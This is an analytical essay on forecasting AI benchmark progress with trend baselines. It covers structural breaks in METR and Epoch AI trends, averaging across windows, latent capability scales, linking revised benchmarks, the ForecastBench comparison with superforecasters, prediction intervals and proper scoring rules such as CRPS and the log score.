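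Analysts also disagreed about when growth in time horizons sped up. Epoch AI dated the change to October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, dates it to February or March 2024 and describes this as puzzling, because the first reasoning model didn't come out until September.

A jump in scores may explain why a fitted trend bends early. In Epoch AI's separate trends for its index, reasoning models first appear 4.7 points above other models, and their scores also rise faster. The two lines, extended backward, cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed (own calculation). If the real change was a jump followed by faster growth, a fit that requires the lines to meet will therefore tend to place the bend too early.

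Even a visible speed-up can be hard to identify as a one-time jump or a new pace. A score that goes from 30 to 50 after years of 10-point gains is on course for 60 if it jumped and for 70 if its growth rate doubled. In 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the data were consistent with a single bump when OpenAI released o3, and expected doubling times of around 170 days over the following two years. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the extra growth came from developers rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, and would stop once reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining. The old trend would then continue, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

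*METR Time Horizons* used a similar argument to predict a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no sign of that return. The evidence from Anthropic also suggests that the speed-up was not a one-time jump. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Mowshowitz describes how the estimated speed-up grew as data accumulated, from at least 1.5 times in one of Anthropic's model reports to about 1.7 in another and 1.9 once METR's report had added newer internal models. Someone who updated a baseline at each step would have moved it in the right direction each time, but a little late.

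A total can also grow faster without a trend break in any of its parts. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose simply because Anthropic's share of the revenue did. Growth in a frontier score can likewise speed up when a faster-improving family of models overtakes a slower one. A forecaster can anticipate this by looking at each family separately, but not by looking only at the record score.

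### Averaging, weighting and restarting

A builder who can't tell whether a break has happened can avoid relying on one window. One way, which Pesaran and Timmermann also studied, is to average forecasts from several windows. Another is to use all the data but give recent years more weight, for instance by halving the weight for each year further back. With four years of gains, the two methods give nearly the same weights. The latest year gets 52% when the four windows are averaged and 53% with halving.

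The table compares them with the two extreme windows, again in expected squared error from estimating the drift (own calculations).

| Estimate of the drift | Growth still 10 | Growth now 12 | Growth now 15 | Growth now 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year only | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All four years | 6.3 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 62.5 |
| Average of the four windows | 9.2 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 32.2 |
| Weights that halve each year | 9.4 | 10.3 | 14.9 | 31.2 |

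Neither method is best when growth hasn't changed or has doubled, but both are always close to the best. In the case between these, both beat any single window, including the two-year one.

In January 2026, METR's three windows gave doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days, or 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, with an average of 2.9. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, or 3.3 doublings a year. Compared with that estimate, the average was the closest, at 0.4 doublings too low, while the longest window was 1.5 too low, the middle one 0.5 too low and the shortest 0.8 too high (own calculations). This is only a rough check, because METR had changed its tasks by November and both sets of estimates may use some of the same models.

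A trend baseline's starting point matters as well as its slope. Clements and Hendry's *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999) traces the worst forecast failures in economics mainly to shifts in the average level or trend of a series, rather than to badly estimated relationships between variables. One of its remedies is to correct each new forecast by the model's latest error, which amounts to restarting from the latest observed value.

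Suppose a trend line rises 10 points a year from a score of 30, and true growth changes to 20. If the line is left alone, it is 10 points too low after one year, 20 after two and 30 after three. A forecaster who restarts the line from the actual score every year, but keeps the old growth rate, is 10 points too low each time. Restarting works even better after a one-time jump, because the restarted line misses only once, while the original line stays too low by the size of the jump. Restarting is the simplest protection because it doesn't require deciding whether a break has occurred, but it can't help with a single forecast several years ahead, where the error in the growth rate accumulates.

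Restarting from the latest value is a problem when that value is unreliable, because all of its error goes into the forecast. This matters little for the record score on an unchanged test, at least if the testing conditions stay the same, but it matters more for a time horizon. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that a baseline restarted from that estimate could have begun several times too high or too low. Starting partway between the latest estimate and the fitted line is a reasonable compromise.

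Climate scientists faced the same choices when warming made their 30-year averages, called climate normals, outdated. *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* (Livezey et al., 2007) compared simple replacements for the fixed normals. One was an average over recent years, with the number of years chosen separately for each record. It worked well except where the trend was very strong or the forecast extended further ahead.

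For those cases they preferred a "hinge", a line that is flat until the mid-1970s and slopes steadily afterwards. The older data help fix the level where the slope starts, which makes the estimate of recent warming more stable without pulling it toward zero. Epoch AI's bent line is similar, but its first part also slopes. The climate hinge has a big advantage because researchers could date it from the behavior of the global climate, while Epoch AI had to find its bend in the same 17 points it used to estimate the slopes.

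### Does adapting just extrapolate noise?

A baseline fitted to a very short window will extrapolate chance variation as if it were a trend, as Epoch AI's index shows. Between March 5 and April 23, 2026, the record rose from 158.6 to 161.7, a pace of 24 points a year. Between June 9 and September 1, no model in the data broke the record, so the pace was zero. Forecasts based on windows this short would have swung between rapid growth and no growth, while Epoch AI's longer fit put growth at a steady 14 points a year (own calculations from Epoch AI's data).

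A good growth rate can still look wrong on a particular day. The table extends the December 2025 record of 155.1 at the two rates Epoch AI had estimated from data up to that month (own calculations).

| Date in 2026 | Actual record | At 15.5 points a year | At 8.3 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 162.5 | 162.7 | 159.2 |
| September 1 | 162.5 | 166.2 | 161.1 |

The faster rate was almost exactly right in June, but the slower one was closer by September. A record-setting model came out on June 9, when the frontier was therefore high relative to its trend, while September 1 followed a long gap without a new record. A fair test of two growth rates has to average over many dates. Epoch AI did this in its April study, partly by drawing straight lines between successive records so that the timing of releases mattered less. The June and September comparison also uses ratings that Epoch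 AI calculated after December, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a further change to the index's method in November 2026.

The objection is therefore right about very short windows, but it doesn't justify using all the history. In the worked example, if growth is still 10, averaging the four windows instead of using the full one raises the expected squared error by about 3, from 6.3 to 9.2. If growth has doubled to 20, averaging lowers the error by about 30, from 62.5 to 32.2. Averaging therefore beats the full window whenever the chance of such a doubling is above 9%. Using last year's gain alone beats averaging only when that chance is above 69% (own calculations).

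For AI benchmarks, the chance probably lies between those limits. If there have been two real breaks since 2019, one in 2024 and one in late 2025 or early 2026, the rate is about two in seven years, or 29% a year. This estimate rests on only two events, and a break needn't double the pace or even increase it. But the range from 9% to 69% is wide enough that a builder can prefer an average of windows to either extreme without a precise estimate.

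## How can a trend be continued when benchmarks saturate or are revised?

A benchmark can saturate before it has produced enough results to fill even a well-chosen fitting window, and the harder test or revised version that follows has little history of its own. Forecasters can instead extrapolate a latent capability score, a single number for a model's general ability that is estimated from its results on many tests.

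### Extrapolating ability and converting it into a score

The method combines a straight line with an S-shaped curve:

latent score = *c* × release date + *d*

benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*a* × latent score + *b*)))

A forecaster fits a line to the latent scores of frontier models and extends it to the forecast date. An S-curve, fitted to past results on the benchmark, then converts the extrapolated latent score into a percentage. Suppose the best latent score is 1.0 and grows by 0.5 a year, and the S-curve has *a* = 4 and *b* = −6. The benchmark score is 12% now, 50% in a year, 88% in two years and 98% in three. The latent score grows steadily, but the benchmark score gains 38 points in each of the first two years and only 10 in the third.

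Substituting the line into the S-curve gives another S-curve with release date as its input. This curve is a straight line on the logit scale, so the two-step method assumes the same kind of growth as logit drift, but it can draw on more data. A forecaster who works from release dates alone has only the few record scores on that benchmark. The two-step method takes the growth rate from the latent scores, which may go back years before the benchmark existed, and it can fit the S-curve to every model tested, including weak ones that never set a record.

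Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published a backtest of this idea in February 2025. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard of openly available models, and compared six methods. Each method started from either the release date or the amount of computation used in training. It then predicted the benchmark score directly or through one of two latent scores:

- **Elo rating.** On the website Chatbot Arena, users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns the votes into ratings. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of its comparisons.
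- **First principal component (PC-1).** This is a weighted sum of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. When predicting a benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues left that benchmark out of the sum.

They sorted the models by release date and divided them into four roughly equal groups. They used an expanding window, fitting each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean squared errors for frontier models, in percentage points.

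| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Measured against a direct forecast from release dates, forecasting from release dates through Elo has a skill score of 0.24, and forecasting through PC-1 has a skill score of 0.34 (own calculation). Using a latent score doesn't always help, since forecasting from training compute through Elo gave the worst result of all. Release date is also a more practical input than training compute, because developers no longer disclose the compute used for most frontier models.

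These results rest on very few data points. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, only nine of the 38 models set a record, and only four of those were in the groups the methods had to predict. All four were released between February and September 2024 (own count from the published scores). Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their test periods lasted only two months and that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

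The backtest also didn't include a no-change forecast. A rough reconstruction from the paper's table of scores suggests that such a forecast would have missed by 6 to 10 points, depending on how the scores are grouped and the errors averaged (own calculation), which is about as good as the best of the six methods. Records don't rise much in two months, so a trend forecast has little room to do better. The backtest is therefore some evidence for forecasting through a latent score rather than directly from the date, but it doesn't show that the two-step method beats a no-change forecast.

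Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their own forecasts because almost all public frontier models had an Elo rating, even though PC-1 had done better. Elo ratings have no ceiling, while PC-1 stops rising once models have mastered all the benchmarks in it. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool, so a rating of 1,300 may represent a different level of ability next year.

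### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated latent scores without any votes. Their method gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, in the same units:

score of *m* on *b* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope *α*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

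A third model can link two models that have no useful test in common. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 1.5 and a new one has a difficulty of 2.5, both with a slope of 4. A weak model with a capability of 1.0 scores 12% on the old test and almost nothing on the new one. A strong model with a capability of 3.0 scores nearly 100% on the old test and 88% on the new one. A third model with a capability of 2.0 scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. These scores place it one unit above the weak model and one unit below the strong one, so the strong model is two units above the weak one.

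Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, minimizing the squared errors across 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Capability and difficulty affect the scores only through the difference between them, so the data can't determine where zero is or how large a unit should be. They set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

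The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This rate can provide a trend baseline for a benchmark with hardly any history. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3.0 and a slope of 4, for example, GPT-5 would score 20% and a frontier model one year later would score 69%. Using the ends of the growth rate's interval changes the 69% forecast to 60% or 78% (own calculations).

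The forecast is much less certain if every model so far has done badly on the benchmark. If GPT-5 scores 5%, the benchmark may have a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.4, or a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 4.1. After a year's growth of 0.55 units, the score would be 32% in the first case and 14% in the second (own calculation). Weaker models' scores don't help distinguish the two cases if they are all close to zero. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make a baseline for those benchmarks too low.

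A single number for ability also leaves out specialization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software fixes, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A baseline that assumes average performance will be too low for a benchmark that developers are working hard on. Ho and colleagues looked for a general effect by comparing benchmarks on which major developers report results with those on which they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

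Latent scores also change after publication, because new results change the whole fit. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 in one edition of its index and 153.1 in a later one. The difference equals only about 24 days of progress at the recent pace (own calculation), but a forecaster should save the edition used.

The bigger problem is that the latent trend isn't stationary either, as the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index shows. When Ho and colleagues included the sparse data from before 2023, their estimated growth rate fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. A straight line fitted in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress. Using latent scores instead of benchmark scores removes the ceiling, but whoever builds the baseline still has to choose which period to fit.

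Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test an automatic alarm for changes in the pace of progress. It usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the growth rate had not changed. A baseline that switched to a faster trend at every alarm would often extrapolate noise.

### When a new version stretches the scale

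A revised test can be linked to the old one if some models have taken both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested two such links by fitting a straight line to the shared models:

new score = *α* + *β* × old score

Forecasters first put each model's scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark on a chosen scale, such as logs or logits. The slope of the new scores against the old ones is *β*. If *β* is 1, the revision moved every model by the same amount, so a trend baseline can keep its growth rate and start from the latest score on the new version. If *β* isn't 1, the revision stretched or compressed the differences between models. The baseline still starts from that latest score, but its growth rate has to be multiplied by *β*.

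Costa used seven models to link versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizons. On a log scale the slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If a baseline fitted to the old version predicts two doublings a year, its forecasts for the new version would be 25% too low after one year and 43% too low after two, even if it starts from the correct new value and the models improve exactly as the old trend predicts (own calculation).

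Forecasters can also use the slope to correct the baseline. On the old version, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing this by the slope of 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR estimated from the new version. Dividing by the ends of Costa's interval instead gives 119 and 162 days, so the correction could be large or negligible (own calculations).

Most of the evidence for stretching comes from two old models, both versions of GPT-4 with horizons under ten minutes. The estimates METR published in January give a slope of 1.26 for the same seven models, probably because METR later lowered its figures for recent ones. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope for the remaining five is 1.03, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1.5 (own calculations). Costa found that dropping any single model left the slope above 1.1, but this check always keeps at least one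 version of GPT-4. A trend fitted only to models from 2025 may therefore need little more than a new starting point, about 23% higher on average, while a trend that goes back to GPT-4 also needs a faster growth rate.

For percentage scores, the slope depends on the scale. Costa compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models tested on both.

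| Scale | Slope from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.976 |
| Probit (similar to logit, but based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Log | 1.984 |

A builder who extrapolates in logits could apparently apply the old growth rate to MMLU-Pro, while one who extrapolates in percentage points would have to raise it by about 30%. The link should therefore use the same scale as the trend. Even on the logit scale, the interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159, so true growth on the new test could be a fifth slower than on the old one. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning. As Costa points out, the comparison can't show that the two tests measure the same thing.

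Six or seven shared models are too few for a firm link. Costa calculates that with so few, a departure from 1 must be about 25% for an analyst to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 shared models with the same spread and noise as the present ones. With twice the spread, about ten models would be enough instead of 31 (own calculation). Retesting a few very weak models along with the latest ones would widen the spread, so it is worth doing.

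Retesting old models on a revised benchmark is hard in practice. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had estimates for. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that connects a model to its tools. Benchmark maintainers could avoid part of the problem by running the new version alongside the old one for a while, before the old models become unavailable.

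Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact. Random error in them tends to flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be steeper than the estimate. Costa recommends a method that allows for errors in the scores from both versions.

### Scores that move without a new model

Elicitation can change a score more than a new model does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when Pimpale and colleagues tested it in a simple setup with three tools and a limit of 50 messages. The best public system built on that model solved 62.2%. In the same setup, the best score rose only from 27% for a model released in June 2024 to 34% for one released in December. Better elicitation of a single model thus raised the score about four times as much as half a year of new models did (own calculation).

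If a series starts with simple setups and ends with elaborate ones, its slope combines progress in models with progress in using them. That may suit a forecaster whose question is about the public record. But a team can catch up on neglected elicitation only once, so a burst of gains from better tools may not continue. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for the start of 2026, 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. A baseline needs to make the same distinction and match the wording of the question. Ho and colleagues' capability estimates, for instance, exclude the many specialized systems built for SWE-bench Verified, so a baseline derived from them would be too low for a question about the overall record.

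Evaluators' software can have a similar effect. When METR moved to a new testing system in January 2026, it ran several models in both systems on the old tasks. The estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models came out five and a half months apart, so a trend drawn through just these two has the horizon doubling every 441 days in the old system and every 155 days in the new one (own calculation). Much of this difference is probably noise, since METR found a statistically significant change for o3 but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three models that it ran on the new tasks got nearly the same horizons in both systems.

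A correction to the analysis can shift the trend even when nobody reruns a model. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If the newest models lost the full 20% and models a year older lost nothing, a doubling time of 131 days would become 148 days (own calculation). METR warns that as models master more of its tasks, its results depend more on choices in the analysis.

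### A human line from 2024

If the question is when AI will reach a fixed level of human performance, that level may also need to be linked across different sets of questions. ForecastBench tests how well AI systems predict real events and compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The superforecasters took part in July 2024, but AI systems have been answering new questions every two weeks since then.

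In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain how the benchmark compares people and systems that answered different questions. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and adjusts it for the difficulty of each question. For questions generated from datasets, the adjustment relies on forecasters who answered questions from several rounds. Suppose the superforecasters scored 0.12 on the old questions, and a model that answered both sets scored 0.15 on the old ones and 0.10 on the new ones. The new questions then seem 0.05 easier, so a later system that scores 0.09 on the new questions would probably score 0.14 on the old ones, worse than the superforecasters. For questions from prediction markets, difficulty is measured by the market's own error.

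In fall 2025, the adjusted score was 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. The two had no questions in common, so they were compared only through other models. The comparison also assumes that differences in difficulty between questions are the same for every forecaster. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the market questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, where AI systems have an advantage. If the share of such questions grows, the systems will seem to gain on the 2024 baseline without having improved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable.

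Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 points a year and extrapolated that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, only about four months before the forecast date, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems could no longer be statistically distinguished from the superforecasters.

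But the setup had changed. The trend came from models with basic prompts and no access to news, while the top system in July searched for current information and combined several models. Even among the models with basic prompts, the growth rate depended on the information included in their prompts. On market questions, models given the market's forecast improved by 0.015 points a year, compared with 0.036 for models without it. Some of the models given the forecast just copied it, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's.

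Frequent testing of many systems also makes an early crossing more likely. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a survey respondent who expected some system to eventually pass the line by chance. A system whose true performance is one standard error worse than the line has a 16% chance of appearing better. With twenty such systems and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears better is 97% (own calculation). The real chance is lower because the systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated.

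The top score on ForecastBench can also fall, unlike on a fixed test, because scores change as more questions resolve. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still was in April. A question about when AI will surpass superforecasters should therefore specify the leaderboard and how long a system has to stay ahead.

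The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which could move the line. At 0.016 points a year, a shift of 0.004 points would change the expected crossing date by three months (own calculation), even if no AI system had become better or worse.

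## How should a baseline express uncertainty, and what counts as beating it?

Many forecasts of AI progress come with probabilities, like the 95% interval for when AI systems would match superforecasters. A single-number baseline can't judge such forecasts fairly, because it amounts to a claim of certainty. Suppose a trend line puts next year's score at 54%, and the question is whether the score will pass 50%. Read literally, the trend line implies a probability of 100%. Another forecaster sees the same line but says 70%, knowing that such lines are right about thresholds 70% of the time. Over many such questions, the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.21 and the trend line's is 0.30, which gives the forecaster a skill score of 0.30 (own calculation). The forecaster's only advantage is knowing how often trend lines are wrong, and a baseline can include that too.

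### An interval around a trend

An interval for a drift forecast can use the earlier formula for its error, written here as a variance. With a drift estimated from *n* past yearly changes and a forecast *h* years ahead:

error variance = *σ*² × (*h* + *h*²/*n*)

With four past changes and a forecast four years ahead, the variance of the forecast error is *σ*² × (4 + 16/4) = 8*σ*². Half of this comes from error in the estimated drift, the second term.

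Suppose a time horizon is now one hour and grew by 1.4, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.6 doublings in the past four years. The drift is 2 doublings a year and *σ* is about 0.5, so the forecast for four years ahead is 8 doublings, or 256 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.4 doublings. Four changes are too few to estimate *σ* well. Using Student's t distribution to allow for this widens a 95% interval from 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast to 3.18 (own calculations).

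| What the interval allows for | 95% interval, four years ahead |
|---|---|
| Future surprises | 66 to 1,000 hours |
| Future surprises and error in the drift | 37 to 1,750 hours |
| Future surprises and error in both the drift and *σ* | 11 to 5,800 hours |

For a percentage score, the builder can do the same calculation in logits and convert the ends of the interval back to percentages. If the lower end falls below the current record, the builder can raise it to the record.

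In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. At every possible past date, they estimated a technology's drift from its five latest yearly changes and forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to momentum, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Their correction for momentum raises the variance in the example from 8*σ*² to about 12.5*σ*² (own calculation). They set the strength of momentum at 0.63 to match the errors, but estimates from the individual technologies were only about 0.25, so momentum may not be the whole explanation.

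The test may still make the formula look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies those would be.

The study also gives a rough *σ* for a benchmark that is too new to have its own. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, and a straight line fitted the relationship well. For something that doubles twice a year, the line gives a *σ* of about 1.5 doublings, three times the figure in the example (own calculation). This is an extrapolation, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, halved in cost only about 1.2 times a year.

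### Intervals from past errors

A builder who doesn't trust a formula can take the interval from a backtest. If 80% of past results fell between 6 points below and 9 points above a rule's one-year forecasts, the 80% interval for its next one-year forecast covers the same range. Backtest errors are better for this than the distances between a fitted line and the points it was fitted to. Farmer and Lafond cite several studies in which intervals based on those distances were too narrow.

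*Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation* (Smith, Suckling and colleagues, 2015) describes an even simpler baseline for global temperature, called Dynamic Climatology. To forecast one year ahead, it adds each past one-year change separately to the latest temperature, and the results form the probability distribution. Smith and colleagues report that this baseline beat forecasts from one large climate model and lost to forecasts from another. Applied to the invented time horizon, it gives four equally likely values for next year: 2.6, 3.7, 4.3 and 6.1 hours. For four years ahead it gives only one value, because the record contains a single four-year change. A baseline for a young benchmark therefore has to use errors from other benchmarks, as Farmer and Lafond pooled errors across technologies.

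Past errors understate future ones after a structural break. Suppose a score has risen by an average of 10 points a year with a *σ* of 5, so that a 95% interval for next year's score reaches about 10 points either side of the forecast. If growth rises to 20 points a year, that interval will contain the score only 48% of the time. A four-year forecast at the old rate will be 40 points too low on average, and its 95% interval will contain the score 2% of the time (own calculations, assuming the old drift is known exactly). Pooling also helps here if some of the other benchmarks have already had breaks, because their errors show how large the misses can be.

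Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested such intervals on about 150 years of data for ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They built 68% intervals for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years and counted how often the outcome fell inside. One of their methods assumes a constant average growth rate with independent yearly surprises, which makes it equivalent to the drift formula. The table gives this method's median results across countries, from Lunsford and West's *Online-Only Appendix* (2024). Persistence is the share of one year's unusual growth that typically carries over into the next.

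| Growth in | Persistence | Inside after 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.10 | 56% | 58% | 57% |
| GDP per person | 0.24 | 65% | 70% | 43% |
| Consumer prices | 0.62 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Population | 0.81 | 28% | 24% | 15% |

The intervals did fairly well where growth soon returned to its average and badly where a change of pace lasted. Allowing for persistence helped, raising the median share of outcomes inside the intervals at 10 years from 50% to 70% across all the series that Lunsford and West classed as plausibly stationary. Assuming that growth never returns to its average made the intervals too wide. They contained 95% of outcomes and were more than six times as long. Changes of pace in AI progress have lasted long enough that a constant-drift interval for a benchmark will probably do about as badly as the one for population.

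### Scoring a whole distribution

Two scores are common for forecasts that give a probability distribution over numbers, and lower is better for both. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the result will be *x* or less, *y* is the actual result, and **1**{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is a Brier score for the question "will the result be *x* or less?", added up over every possible *x*. It has the same unit as the quantity being forecast and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

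The log score looks only at the result:

log score = −ln *p*(*y*)

where *p*(*y*) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe.

The two baselines in the next table are normal distributions centered on 50%, one with a standard deviation of 10 points and the other with 2 (own calculations).

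| Baseline | CRPS if the result is 51% | CRPS if 58% | Log score if 51% | Log score if 58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (10 points) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Narrow (2 points) | 0.7 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 9.6 |

The narrow baseline wins only if the result is close to 50%, so we can't tell from one result which width is right. Over many questions, the right width wins. If results vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the long-run averages are as follows (own calculations, ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%).

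| Forecast | Average CRPS | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline at 50%, standard deviation 2 | 7.0 | 14.1 |
| Baseline at 50%, standard deviation 10 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Baseline at 50%, standard deviation 30 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Forecaster at 54%, standard deviation 10 | 6.1 | 3.8 |

The forecaster always aims four points too high, so they deserve no credit for skill. Yet their CRPS skill score is 0.13 against the overconfident baseline and −0.08 against the calibrated one. A forecast can easily beat a baseline that is overconfident or much too wide just by having a sensible width, without better predicting where the score is heading.

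The baseline that is too narrow gets the better CRPS, but the one that is too wide gets a much better log score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so an evaluator has to decide which mistakes matter. The log score is infinitely bad if something happens that the forecast ruled out. Some critics think this is too harsh, but one of Smith's coauthors, who works in insurance, considers it desirable because extreme model failures have caused much of the distress in financial services.

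Smith and colleagues object to the CRPS because it can reward a forecast that assigned almost no probability to the actual result. Suppose someone thinks a score is equally likely to be near 40% or near 70%, depending on whether a new model comes out in time. A result of 55% gives this forecast its best possible CRPS but a terrible log score. Such forecasts are reasonable for benchmarks, where a single release can decide the outcome, so both scores are worth reporting. Giving every outcome a small minimum probability, which Smith and colleagues compare to a safety margin in engineering, prevents infinite log scores.

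Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which divide by the baseline's score, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster may gain by misstating their beliefs. For the Brier score, the gain becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows. With few questions, the possible gain is another reason to subtract the average scores instead of dividing.

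### From a trend to a date

A trend line can also supply probabilities for the question "In which year will the score reach *X*?" The chance that it has done so by year *h* is the chance that the forecast distribution for that year gives to values of *X* or more. With the drift formula, this is the probability that a t-distributed variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom is below

(latest score + *h* × drift − *X*) ÷ (*σ*√(*h* + *h*²/*n*))

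Subtracting each year's result from the next year's gives the probability that the score first reaches *X* in the later year. In the time-horizon example, reaching 32 hours takes five doublings. The trend line reaches 32 hours after two and a half years, so a single-number baseline would be "year 3". The table shows the probabilities (own calculations).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Later |
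|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by the end of the year | 1% | 17% | 78% | 94% | 97% | |
| First reached in the year | 1% | 16% | 61% | 16% | 3% | 3% |

If the horizon reaches 32 hours in year 4, a forecaster who gave that year 40% has a log score of 0.92, compared with 1.83 for the baseline. The subtraction assumes that a score stays above *X* once it passes it, which is true of records but not of a simulated random walk. A more careful method is to simulate thousands of paths, with releases at realistic intervals, and record when each path first passes *X*. Farmer and Lafond use a related calculation to estimate the chance that solar panels will be cheaper than a competing technology by a given date.

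The choice of questions can bias the scores. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early, such as one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A question like this can only resolve early as "yes". Scoring only the benchmark questions that have already resolved therefore favors anyone who expects fast progress, as with the OSWorld-Verified question. Paleka and colleagues advise using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the time of the evaluation. For forecasts of when benchmarks will reach a threshold, the evaluator can instead check whether each benchmark had reached its threshold by the same day.

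### How much evidence is a win?

A forecaster may beat a well-built baseline by luck. The usual check is a test that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. For each question, subtract the forecaster's error or score from the baseline's to get a difference *d*. Then compare the average difference with its standard error:

DM = average *d* ÷ √(estimated variance of *d* ÷ number of questions)

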